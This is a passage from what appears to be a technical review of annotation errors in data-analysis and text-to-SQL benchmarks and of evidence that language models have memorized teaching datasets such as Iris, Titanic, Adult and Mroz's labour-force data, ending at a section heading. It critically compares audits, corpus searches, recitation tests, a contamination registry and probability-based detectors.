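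Error rates are highest in benchmarks where an agent answers questions by writing database queries. Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of them, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They had an AI agent check each reference query by running test queries on the database, for up to 30 rounds per item. Human experts then reviewed every flagged item and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere. In one BIRD item, the annotators had taken "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten. In one Spider 2.0-Snow item, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude.

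A much broader audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), covered 168 benchmarks in many fields.

| Audit | Items checked | Faulty items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, QRData | 411 | 18 | 4.4% |
| Jin and Zhu, BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 263 | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu, Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 76 | 62.8% |
| *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, 168 benchmarks | 34,285 | about 8,800 with major issues | 25.7% |

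These percentages measure different things. Zeng and colleagues report only one type of unmistakable fault, so 4.4% is a minimum for QRData. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions, which are part of the problem in 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD items. Experts from the company Arcwise had earlier found 161 faulty items in the same BIRD set.

Errors in BIRD affected agents' scores and rankings. Jin and Zhu took 100 random items from its larger development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and reran 16 agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 would mean identical order).

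The agent CHESS was initially marked wrong on 12 items but gained credit after Jin and Zhu corrected only the reference queries. On 11 of these items, its original query agreed with the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had counted repeated entries more than once. A weaker agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five items and received credit for it. Faulty reference answers therefore add noise and also favour agents that make the same mistakes as the annotators.

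### The case for textbooks

For BIRD, two annotators independently wrote new answers, and an expert then reviewed the result. If that process leaves errors in half the items, benchmark developers have little reason to think that writing new answers is safer than reusing existing ones. Students and teachers have worked through textbook solutions for years, and many of them write to the author when they get a different answer.

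Some of the history supports the idea that wide use helps expose a dataset's errors. Bezdek and colleagues discovered the Iris errors while writing a book, and the Johnson and Wichern textbook they consulted had the correct value for flower 90. The Pima zeros and the German Credit coding errors, which Grömping documented, also came to light because so many people used the data. The same faults in an obscure dataset might never have been found.

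But the process is slow. Bezdek and colleagues guessed that perhaps a thousand papers had used Iris before they reported the problem, and they could not establish which copy most of those papers had used. German Credit had been available at UCI for 25 years before the corrected version appeared. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, researchers were still extracting borrowers' sex from the faulty column years later.

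Readers also find some errors much more easily than others. A student who reworks an exercise will notice an arithmetic slip, but will reproduce an error in the category labels and conclude that the book is right, because both worked from the same file and description. Rerunning a benchmark's own solution can miss errors for the same reason. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written rules, traces errors that the reference answers and the reruns shared.

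Long use is therefore a fairly good reason to trust the calculations in a printed solution, but a weaker reason to trust the labels on the data. This applies only to the version that people used, not to a reworded exercise or an answer written by a language model, as in *DSAEval*.

### What the audits leave unknown

Auditors tend to choose datasets that are famous or already under suspicion, so averaging the faults found in Iris, German Credit and Pima would not give an error rate for teaching datasets in general. Most files that accompany textbooks have no published audit. They could contain fewer errors than the famous datasets because fewer people have handled them, or more because fewer people have read them closely enough to notice mistakes.

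Audits also miss errors in the items they cover. Jin and Zhu's AI agent found 86% of the errors that the Arcwise experts had reported, and about 228 faulty items in total. If it caught 86% of all errors, the true number would be around 266, close to the 263 in the final count. That is reassuring only if the undiscovered errors are as easy to spot as the ones the experts found, and they are probably harder. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12, and the paper notes that others may remain.

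Audits can also overstate error rates by flagging correct items. The human experts rejected 17% of the flags that Jin and Zhu's agent raised on BIRD items. The 25.7% figure for 168 benchmarks comes from an automated audit, so some of those "major issues" may not be errors either. That audit found the lowest rate, 13.2%, in mathematics, where items usually have numerical answers and fixed scoring rules. Like those items, textbook statistics exercises have definite answers, but they also depend on a data file, which adds possible sources of error.

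The choice of items can also bias an audit. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which audits a data-engineering benchmark, examined only the tasks that one agent had failed. This is an economical way to find good work that was marked wrong, since a full run takes days and costs hundreds of dollars. But it cannot find cases where a faulty reference answer gave the agent an undeserved point, so corrections based on it will mostly raise that agent's score.

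None of these audits reworked a random sample of textbook exercises from the original data, so the error rate of textbook answers has not been measured. A benchmark developer would most want to know that rate before reusing the answers.

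## Searches of training corpora for teaching datasets

A task with a correct reference answer is still a poor test if the model was trained on that answer. The most direct way to check is to search the training corpus for the benchmark's data or solutions. If researchers find a match, they can read the record to see whether the answer appeared with it, rather than infer exposure from the model's behavior.

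Researchers can search a training corpus only if its developer has published it, and the companies behind the leading models have not published theirs. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models for anyone to download but did not disclose the text it trained them on. When the training data is unpublished, researchers have to rely on memorization tests, which check whether a model can reproduce parts of a dataset.

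### How to find a table in a corpus

For ordinary prose, researchers look for long runs of identical words. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduces a compressed index that lets anyone search 45.6 terabytes of text for an exact phrase. The paper compares 24 widely used benchmarks with three large corpora and finds non-trivial overlap for 12 of them.

Tables are harder to find, because people can reorder the rows and columns, or rename the columns, without changing the data. In the labour force data, the column for the number of young children is named kids5 in one copy that R Documentation describes, k5 in another, child6 in R Documentation's *Labor Supply Data*, and kidslt6 in the package for Wooldridge's textbook. The neighbouring columns differ too. The woman in row 728 is 41 and has no young children and three older ones. The longest unbroken run of values that the first two copies share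 for her is 0, 3, 41, and a search for that string would return many unrelated matches.

Researchers can match column names, which is fast but misses copies with renamed columns. Matching values column by column catches those copies, but researchers must first work out which columns correspond.

### Tabula-8B and its training tables

Tabula-8B is one of the few models whose training tables outsiders could search for a teaching dataset. Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, built it to predict one column of a table from the others. They trained it on T4, a corpus of about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows, which they made by filtering TabLib, a public collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web archive Common Crawl. The filters removed duplicates, non-English tables and tables that contained program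 code, among other things.

For each table, Gardner and colleagues' software picked one column to predict, largely at random. It turned each row into short sentences ("The precipitation is 1.0") followed by a question about the chosen column. They then trained Llama 3-8B further on these texts to produce Tabula-8B. In their tests on 329 public datasets, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than standard methods given the same small number of labelled examples.

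Gorla and Puduppully retested the model on 165 of those datasets, all from Kaggle, and showed it four labelled examples each time. They then searched T4 for records from the datasets where it scored highest.

### The labour force data

One of those datasets was about women's participation in the labour force. In 99.6% of cases, Tabula-8B correctly predicted whether a woman worked. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows in T4, each with the correct label. The column names differed slightly, and the labels were "yes" or "no" in T4 but 1 or 0 in the benchmark.

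They use the dataset's Kaggle name and never mention Mroz, but it can be safely inferred that the data is his. The number of rows is the same, and the benchmark's columns include the distinctive kids5 and kids618 from the first R help page. The score and the reported improvement over the baseline imply that the more common answer makes up 56.8% of the rows, which matches the share of Mroz's women who worked (428 of 753). The T4 copy has the column names and yes/no labels of the eight-column version that R Documentation also describes. The benchmark and the training corpus therefore seem to contain versions of the same classroom data from two different R packages.

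Gorla and Puduppully conclude that the model was trained on every test example. The search can't establish this, because Tabula-8B trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens (word fragments). If training drew tables at random, a table that occurs once in T4 had roughly an 8% chance of being used. With four slightly different copies, the chance that at least one was used rises to about 28%. Even if one was used, the model might have been trained to predict a different column from the one in the test, such as whether the woman's husband went to college. The data may also have been in the undisclosed text that Meta used earlier to train Llama 3.

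The score is weak evidence of memorization because the benchmark's version of the dataset reveals the label. Its input columns include the woman's hours of work and her wage, which are both zero in the printed example of a woman who did not work. The row number also reveals the label, because the women who worked come first in the file. In Gardner and colleagues' tests, XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees and had no access to T4, reached 98.6% from 32 labelled examples.

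Finding the shortcut takes some skill, however. A comparison model that Gorla and Puduppully trained without tables scored only about 70% with four examples. Tabula-8B may have memorized the women's records, or it may have learned from millions of other tables to look for a column that gives away the answer. A rerun without the hours, wages and row numbers would help distinguish between these explanations.

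### Repeated records and leaked associations

The corpus contains the whole test set for the labour force data. In financial data, Gorla and Puduppully found individual records repeated across several tables, with the answer included. One task is to identify which of four price ranges contains Bitcoin's closing price on a given day. The record for 27 May 2019 appears in three separate parts of T4, and the record for 20 April 2021 in four. They found similar matches for Netflix, Tesla and Yahoo share-price datasets and for a second Bitcoin dataset.

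These tasks also have a shortcut, because the input includes an "adjusted" closing price, which equals the closing price unless there has been a dividend or a share split. For 27 May 2019 both are 8,805.78, so the model only has to pick the range that contains a number already in the input.

In the remaining form of leakage, a training corpus can reveal answers without containing any test records. In a log of workouts on Peloton exercise equipment, the model has to give the day of the week from the date and other details. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the workout IDs, times and instructors' names and found no match. But they found 844 records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", including 637 from power grid monitoring and 91 from bus schedules. A model could learn the weekday from these tables.

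Row matching misses this kind of leakage because it compares test rows with training rows, and the useful information is in rows about something else. Researchers have to work out what fact would solve the task and then search for that fact. The same leakage could occur with teaching data. A model trained on text saying that women were more likely than men to survive the Titanic could answer a question about survival by sex even if its training data contained no passenger records. Like QRData's questions about causes, such a question would have poor task validity, whether or not the knowledge counts as contamination.

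By Gorla and Puduppully's count, eight of the ten highest-scoring datasets had some form of contamination.

### How much of the score needed a leak

Gorla and Puduppully used several controls to find out what else could explain the scores. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. On a stroke dataset, Tabula-8B scored 94.9%, the same as this baseline. Tabula-8B did no better than the baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets.

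For comparison, they also trained the same Llama 3-8B on 50,000 examples of general instructions and responses, with no tables, and called this model Alpaca after the instruction set. On the 119 datasets with ordinary categories, the original Llama averaged 47.7%, Alpaca 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. Alpaca's improvement over Llama was therefore about two thirds of Tabula-8B's, without any training on tables.

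Leakage accounts for little of Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca. The lead fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points when Gorla and Puduppully excluded five datasets that they counted as contaminated. Leakage could still explain some of the most impressive individual scores.

In the other 46 datasets, the answer is a number and the model has to choose one of four ranges. Alpaca did badly on these, perhaps because it had not been trained on this format. Gorla and Puduppully therefore trained another version, Alpaca+Q, with 10,000 added examples in this format from 20 of the datasets, and compared it with Tabula-8B on the remaining 26.

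| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B, points above baseline | Alpaca+Q, points above baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and financial | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Other | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |

Tabula-8B has an advantage only on the kind of data that Gorla and Puduppully had found repeatedly in T4, and they attribute this advantage to contamination. The pattern fits that explanation, but training on tables could also produce it by making a model better at placing a visible number in a range. That skill helps mainly where one column reveals the answer, as in the share-price data.

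Neither model beat the baseline by much on the other 14 datasets, so that result is also less informative than it looks. The comparison had to exclude the 20 datasets used to train Alpaca+Q, including some non-financial ones on which Tabula-8B did far better. On one about earthquakes, for example, Tabula-8B scored 86.1% against a baseline of 30.3%.

Alpaca+Q's training data may also have included test data. Judging by their titles, four of its 20 training datasets contain health insurance charges, and XGBoost's identical scores on two of them in Gardner and colleagues' tests suggest that those two are copies. A fifth dataset with a similar title was in the test, and Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% on it, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B. Leaving it out would change the −0.1 to roughly +1, still far below 17.9. But if the fifth dataset is also a copy, it shows how easily researchers can miss copies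 even when they are looking for contamination.

The controls also weaken the Peloton finding. Alpaca+Q never trained on T4, yet it got the weekday right 94% of the time. The 844 matching records were evidently not needed for that accuracy, although Llama's original training text may have contained the same dates and weekdays.

### The original developers' position

Gardner and colleagues had already looked for overlap and concluded that it mattered little. They flagged a test dataset if some table in T4 contained all of its column names. This rule flagged 102 of the 329 datasets, or 31%. A stricter rule that also required the same number of columns flagged 62. They thought the looser rule would overcount, because common names such as "Date" match by accident, so they reported that at most a third of the test datasets might be in T4.

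Gardner and colleagues then compared scores on flagged and unflagged datasets. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was bigger on the unflagged ones, the opposite of what they would expect if leaks had inflated the results. They suggested several reasons why leaks might do little harm, including the small share of T4 used in training and the random shuffling of rows.

Those reasons deserve some weight, but "at most a third" is not a true upper limit. The copy of the labour force data that Gorla and Puduppully found has fewer columns than the benchmark's version and names several of them differently, so the rule could not have matched it. An appendix also gives the number of tables searched as 1.55 million, far fewer than the 4 million reported for the corpus. Gardner and colleagues gave stock-price column names as an example of likely false alarms, but some of those alarms turned out to be real.

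Any leaked dataset that the search missed went into the supposedly clean group and could have raised Tabula-8B's average there. The two groups also differ in difficulty, since XGBoost, which was not trained on T4, did better on the unflagged datasets too. A cleaner test would be to train the model twice, with and without the matching tables, and compare its scores on the same datasets.

### Other teaching datasets, and agents

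Gorla and Puduppully focused on the highest scores, so their results do not show how often teaching datasets occur in T4. They also could not search the whole corpus, which fills about 150 large archives, and failing to find a dataset would not prove it was absent. Their full results include several other well-known teaching datasets, on which Tabula-8B was much less impressive.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Tabula-8B | Alpaca | Search of T4 |
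|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labour force | 56.8% | 99.6% | 70.3% | All 753 rows found |
| Titanic | 61.6% | 78.6% | 67.0% | None reported |
| Pima diabetes | 65.1% | 68.4% | 68.1% | None reported |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 57.3% | 64.6% | None reported |

T4 draws on GitHub, so it may well contain Titanic, Pima and German Credit. If it does, exposure to these datasets did not enable the model to recall most of their labels. A search that starts from high scores will miss such cases and overstate how much exposure usually helps.

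Tabula-8B also differs from an agent in that it receives one row as text and returns a label, without opening a file or running code. Leaked rows can help it a great deal because its whole task is to predict the missing label. An agent usually gains more from a published answer or a standard method than from leaked rows. T4 is a poor place to look for either, since it consists of tables and its filters removed code.

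Text corpora are more likely to contain worked textbook solutions. With an index like the one in *Infini-gram mini*, researchers could search for the regression command that R users run on the labour force data, or for the coefficient 0.2212 near the word "education". They would need to search for many variants, because one page may round the coefficient to 0.221 and another may give the equivalent odds ratio of about 1.25. Neither the comparison of 24 benchmarks nor the search of T4 was designed to find worked solutions this way.

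## Tests of whether models have memorized teaching datasets

If a developer keeps its training text secret, researchers can still test the finished model by showing it part of a dataset and asking for the rest. When the missing part is something nobody could work out, such as an arbitrary six-digit number, a correct reply means that the model was trained on the data. A wrong reply is much weaker evidence that the data was absent from training.

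### Four tests on a data file

A teaching dataset usually circulates as a text file with its rows in a fixed order, so a model can memorize it like any other text. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) introduced four tests for such memorization in *Elephants Never Forget*, and several later papers reuse them.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The column names and the first few rows | The rows that follow, exactly |
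| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row, exactly |
| Feature completion | One row with a single value missing | The missing value, exactly |
| First token | The same kind of excerpt as in row completion | Only the first token of the next row |

The researchers first show the model solved examples from other datasets, which demonstrate the task without revealing anything about the dataset under test. For the header test, they cut the file off at a random point in each of rows 2, 4, 6 and 8, ask the model to continue from each cut, and keep the best of the four replies. The model passes if it completes at least the next row.

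Feature completion needs a column in which nearly every row has a different value. In the labour force data, the rest of the family's income would be a good choice, but the number of young children would not, since most of the women had none and a model could simply answer zero. For the first-token test, the researchers calculate how often a model would be right if it always gave the most common first token. If the rows are in random order, only a model that has seen the file can beat that rate.

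In one test, GPT-4 continued the opening rows of the Adult dataset for seven rows without an error, which is strong evidence that it had memorized them. Each row includes a census weight such as 234721. Even if GPT-4 could have narrowed each weight down to 1,000 candidates, the chance of guessing all seven would be 1 in 10²¹.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recite

The main results are now history, because they concern OpenAI's models of 2023 and early 2024.

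| Dataset | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Missing value | Values completed, GPT-3.5 | Values completed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | No suitable column | – | – |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | Malic acid | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | Passenger's name | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Pima diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | Family-history score | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
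| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | Census weight | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | Median income | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris dataset from its first few lines. It also reproduced rows of the Titanic dataset, including whether each passenger survived, which is the prediction target in most exercises on that dataset.

The Pima results depend heavily on the test. GPT-3.5 completed only 18 of 250 rows but supplied the missing family-history score 237 times. Row completion requires recalling which woman comes next in the file, whereas feature completion provides her other measurements, which identify her. Both models had evidently memorized most of the records, but not always their order.

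For Adult and California Housing, the models passed the header test and failed the others. GPT-4 correctly predicted the first token of the next Adult row 27% of the time, against 26% for the best simple method. Bordt and colleagues point out that the opening rows of popular datasets often appear in notebooks. Analysts commonly print these rows when they load a file, so public text contains Adult's first few rows far more often than its other 32,000 or so.

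The models recited nothing from datasets that became available after their training. These included two extracts from the 2022 American Community Survey and Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset that Kaggle released in 2022. The models also failed to recite FICO, a credit dataset that people can download only after signing an agreement, although they knew its column names. This requirement may have kept the file out of the training text while papers about it got in.

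Open models memorized less. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B all passed the header test on Titanic, Adult, Pima, Wine and Iris. Iris was the only dataset for which all three could also complete rows from the middle of the file, though Gemma could do this for Titanic too.

### Results from 2026

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) ran the same tests on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, using the Adult census dataset. The model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly, including the census weights. It then failed to complete any of 25 random rows or fill in any of 25 missing weights. It got 8 of 25 first tokens right, while always guessing the most common token would have gotten 7. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern.

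Twenty-five queries are few, however. If a model has memorized a share q of the rows, the chance that 25 random queries all miss them is

(1 − q)²⁵,

which is still about 5% when q is 11%. Nnona's zeros are therefore compatible with memory of some 3,600 of Adult's 32,561 rows. With 250 queries, as in the tests on GPT-4, the same calculation leaves room for only about 1.2%.

Models can also reproduce a dataset's opening rows without being asked for them. In a separate experiment, Nnona gave a model only the column names of the Adult dataset and had it write 300 rows of similar data. About 210 were exact copies of rows among the file's first 25.

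Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by removing every row of one class from a dataset, such as all the flowers of one Iris species. They gave the model the remaining rows with their labels and asked it to label the removed ones. A method that learns only from the prompt never sees the missing label, so it scores zero, as all eight conventional methods did. Claude gave almost all the removed rows their original labels for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and most of them for Wine and a dataset called "bank".

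They call this "direct evidence of dataset memorisation", but it is weaker evidence than reciting the data would be. The labels were whole numbers, so a model given examples of only classes 0 and 1 could reasonably answer 2 for flowers unlike any in the examples. That strategy works best when the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in Iris, Wine and the breast cancer data. The result is good evidence that Claude used something from outside the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model remembered rows.

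No comparable results appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Nnona needed only 304 queries. Developers of language models for tables have rarely checked for contamination. Gorla and Puduppully found only one paper in that field that addressed it, by Gardner and colleagues on Tabula-8B. Another paper, on UniPredict, used several copies of the Pima and Titanic data without discussing the risk.

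### Correct replies that prove nothing

A model can complete part of a row correctly without having memorized the row. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024), lists other explanations. The model may have learned how the columns relate, either from the dataset itself or from similar ones, or it may just be good at guessing.

GPT-4 completed two of 250 rows in FICO, a file it had probably never seen. In a shorter run of 25 queries, it completed one row, which was just −9 repeated, and the file contains many such rows. Iris has many near-duplicate rows, so Bordt's team judged GPT-3.5's 35 correct rows to be ambiguous evidence of memorization. They made these judgements by hand, considering how much the rows vary, and set no numerical threshold.

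In Nnona's test, Gemini filled in a person's level of education correctly 25 times out of 25, but it could have inferred the answer from another column in Adult that gives the same information as a number. For each categorical column, Nnona therefore compared Gemini with a conventional model trained to predict that column from the others. Gemini scored higher on some columns, such as family relationship, but never by more than chance could explain. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), a study of data cleaning, also uses baselines to separate predictable cells from remembered ones.

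Researchers sometimes accept weak evidence of memorization. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) concludes that GPT-4o had memorized a heart disease dataset because the model supplied the right column names and "realistic rows". The column names show that the model knows about the dataset. Only exact rows would show memorization, because a model can produce realistic ones by informed guessing.

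### A multiple-choice test

Silvestri and colleagues designed a framework, first posted in 2025, to detect exposure to a dataset even when a model cannot recite any of it, and to interpret the results by a fixed rule. They use two kinds of question, each with five options. In a completion question, the model sees a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and must choose the missing values. In an existence question, it sees five complete rows and must choose the one that is in the dataset.

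They ask 200 questions of each kind about each of four versions of the dataset:

| Version | What the researchers change | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | Everything it knows |
| Like | They redraw each column separately, so the rows no longer describe real cases | How common each value is |
| Swapped | They replace each value with another from the same column, and turn high numbers into low ones | The pattern of which values occur together |
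| Obfuscated | They hide the dataset's name, the column names and the category names | The numbers and the structure of the rows |

A model's score means little without a comparison, so the test includes three simple baselines. The first picks an option at random. The second picks the option whose values are most common in the dataset, scoring each option by multiplying the frequencies of its values. For example, an option that fills two hidden columns with values found in 60% and 10% of rows scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while an option with 20% and 20% scores 0.04, so the baseline picks the first. The third draws an option at random with probabilities proportional to these scores, so between those two it would choose the first 60% of the time.

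To compare a model with a baseline, they use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the baseline got right. If the two were equally good, each of these b + c questions would be like a coin toss, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would rarely be far from zero.

Suppose that, of 200 questions, the model and the baseline both answer 14 correctly, the model alone answers 56 correctly, the baseline alone answers 26 correctly, and both get the other 104 wrong. The model scores 35% and the baseline 20%. The test statistic is z = (56 − 26)/√(56 + 26) ≈ 3.3. A gap this large in the model's favour would arise by luck about 5 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0005). This is below the threshold of 1 in 100, so the model counts as contaminated.

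Comparing models with a simulated guesser adds unnecessary noise to the test, because random guessing among five options is known to score 20% on average. On 200 questions, a model would need about 27% to pass the threshold if it were compared with that fixed figure. It needs about 30% when compared with a guesser that happens to score 20%, and more if the guesser scores higher. Variation in the guesser's score may explain why the test flagged Mistral 7B with 32% on Titanic but not Llama-8B with 35% on Iris.

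### The contamination registry

Silvestri's team published a registry of results for six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on eight public datasets. The Credit dataset covers credit card customers and is not the German Credit data. Blood covers blood donors, and Gamma contains telescope readings. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores on completion questions.

| Dataset | Models flagged, of 6 | Real | Like | Obfuscated |
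|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 58% | 47% | 18% |
| Titanic | 6 | 47% | 41% | 25% |
| Credit | 5 | 49% | 30% | 54% |
| Iris | 4 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Blood | 0 | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| Diabetes | 0 | 20% | 19% | 32% |
| Gamma | 0 | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Mushroom | 0 | 20% | 17% | 15% |

The registry counts a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real version. This rule is questionable because a model can also do so with ordinary knowledge. One of the published Adult questions concerns a married man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week. Three of the five options list his occupation as farming or fishing, one as clerical and one as professional. His degree suggests the professional option, so a model can choose it without having seen Adult.

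On Titanic, the models averaged 27 points above chance on the real data and 21 points above chance on the "like" version, whose scrambled rows describe no real passenger. About three quarters of their advantage therefore came from knowing which values are common, which they could have learned from the Titanic file or from general knowledge of ships and families. On Adult, all six models beat the random guesser, but none did significantly better than either of the two baselines that use only the frequency of each value.

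The Credit result probably has little to do with memorization, because the models did slightly better after the researchers removed every name that could identify the dataset. The file lists each customer's bills for six consecutive months, so a model can often choose the hidden bill by its similarity to the bills from neighbouring months. None of the three baselines can do this, since each treats every column separately. When the researchers hid half the columns, which probably removed many of those neighbouring bills, the five models they retested dropped from an average of 51% to 20%.

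Silvestri and colleagues defend the rule as a deliberate choice. They argue that a model that beats random guessing has usable information about the dataset, so nobody can treat the data as fully unseen. They regard beating the other two baselines as evidence of stronger contamination. On Titanic, four of the six models beat at least one of these two, as did all four flagged models on Iris. They also ran the test on a synthetic dataset that no model could have seen, and it flagged no models.

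The synthetic dataset is a useful check on how the questions were built, but its columns have no meaning, so general knowledge could not help a model answer them. A new census extract would be a stricter control because no model could have been trained on it, but general knowledge would still help, such as the fact that people with professional degrees seldom work as farmhands. Until someone runs such a control, Iris and Titanic are the registry's best-supported entries, and its findings on Adult and Credit are weaker evidence than they appear.

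### Why the Diabetes results differ

GPT-4 reproduced the Pima diabetes data, while the registry shows no sign of exposure to it. Both results can be correct because they come from different models. Bordt's team found that Llama 3 70B could reproduce the opening rows of Pima but could not complete later ones. Silvestri's questions favour rows with unusual values from anywhere in the file, so they would be unlikely to detect memorization limited to the opening rows.

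The questions differ too. GPT-4's best result was on the family-history score, which has three decimal places and is almost unique to each woman. Silvestri's team prefer to hide the numerical columns with the largest variance. The family-history score varies by only fractions of a point, so their questions would tend to leave it visible.

They also reran Bordt's tests on small open models, found almost no recitation of Adult or Titanic, and concluded that recitation is too coarse a measure. However, they report that Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows perfectly but got none of 250 first tokens right. The two tests use the same prompts, and a perfect row has to begin with the right token, so the first-token zeros must come from an error in the software or the scoring, which makes the other zeros harder to trust.

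### Standard causal graphs

The answers to many QRData items come from published causal graphs, which a model could also have memorized. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 have memorized the standard graphs that researchers use to evaluate methods for discovering causes.

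The model received a graph's name and had to list its variables, or received the name and all the variables and had to list the arrows between them. In other versions, it received part of the answer and had to supply the rest. Each reply received an F1 score, which is 1 when the model lists every correct item and no others.

| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and the variables |
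|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The perfect scores for arrows are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem. Asia, Cancer and Earthquake are tiny teaching examples, and a model given a list containing "smoker" and "cancer" can infer the arrow between them even if the graph was not in its training data. The model's recall of Alarm's variables is much better evidence, because the graph represents a hospital monitoring system with 37 variables, and no one could deduce the full list from the name. However, the model recovered only some of Alarm's arrows, which it would need to answer a benchmark question about causes from memory.

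On four graphs from recent scientific papers, the same two tests gave scores of zero. This contrast exaggerates the role of memory. Elsewhere in the paper, a language-model method scored 0.54 on one of these new graphs, which describes Alzheimer's disease, so a model can guess some of its arrows. A score of zero suggests that the model declined to answer or replied in a form that the scoring did not accept. The scores for the older graphs are also erratic. For Child, the model listed every variable from the name alone, but its score fell to 0.11 when the researchers gave it a quarter of them to start with.

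### Methods that use probabilities

Some methods examine the probability a model assigns to each token of a benchmark item, without asking it to recite anything. Liu and colleagues checked QRData this way. These methods work badly for single items. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters in which such methods did barely better than chance at identifying training texts.

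Pooling many items makes a weak signal easier to detect. A method that is right 52% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, is useless on a single item. On 2,500 items, it would be right about 1,300 times. Guessing would be right about 1,250 times, with a standard deviation of 25, so the excess begins to be noticeable.

CoDeC, which *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces, measures how an item's probability changes when another item from the same dataset comes before it. For unfamiliar material, the extra example usually helps, because it shows the model the format and style. If the model has memorized the item, the extra text can get in the way. The method computes

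Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone,

and the contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied CoDeC to mathematics and logic questions rather than tables. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B had a CoDeC score of 45.9%. Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training text predates the benchmark, scored 14.9%. Because an unexposed model can score well above zero, Qwen's score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

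A score of zero can also mislead. Falcon3-3B scored 78.1% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Senatorov and colleagues kept the wording of each problem but redefined the arithmetic operations, so that "plus" no longer meant addition. The model's score dropped to zero, although its exposure to the problems in training was presumably unchanged.

CoDeC also needs the probabilities of the text in the prompt, which companies with closed models generally do not provide.

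### Exposure that the tests miss

Whether a model reproduces memorized information can depend on how the prompt is written. In ordinary conversation, GPT-4 replied that it did not know the FICO dataset's column names because it had never seen the dataset. It listed the column names when Bordt and colleagues first showed it examples from other datasets.

The tester's file also has to match the version the model memorized. The labour force data circulate in at least four versions with different columns, so a model that memorized one could fail a row test on another.

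Silvestri's preference for unusual rows can also hide exposure. The correct option in such rows often contains rare values, so a model that chooses the option that looks most plausible will do worse than chance. On the synthetic dataset, the six models averaged 15% on completion questions. A model with a little knowledge of a dataset might therefore score only 20%, the chance level, and go unflagged.

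For agents, the most important omission in these tests is knowledge about a dataset beyond its rows. GPT-3.5 could not complete a single random row of California Housing. But when Bordt and colleagues gave it only the dataset's name and column names, it generated new rows whose correlations closely matched those in the real file. Such a model could answer a question about how income relates to house prices without opening the data, even though it would appear unexposed on every test except the header test. None of these studies tested whether a model could recall a published regression coefficient or the standard list of variables in a textbook model.

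## Experiments that compare familiar, altered and new data

A model that can recite the Titanic passenger records has clearly seen them, but this does not show how much memory raises its benchmark score. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare scores with and without the exposure. Some disguise data that a model knows, while others deliberately train models on test questions or use tasks that appeared after a model's training ended. With each method, it is difficult to change only the exposure.

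### The same rows in four formats

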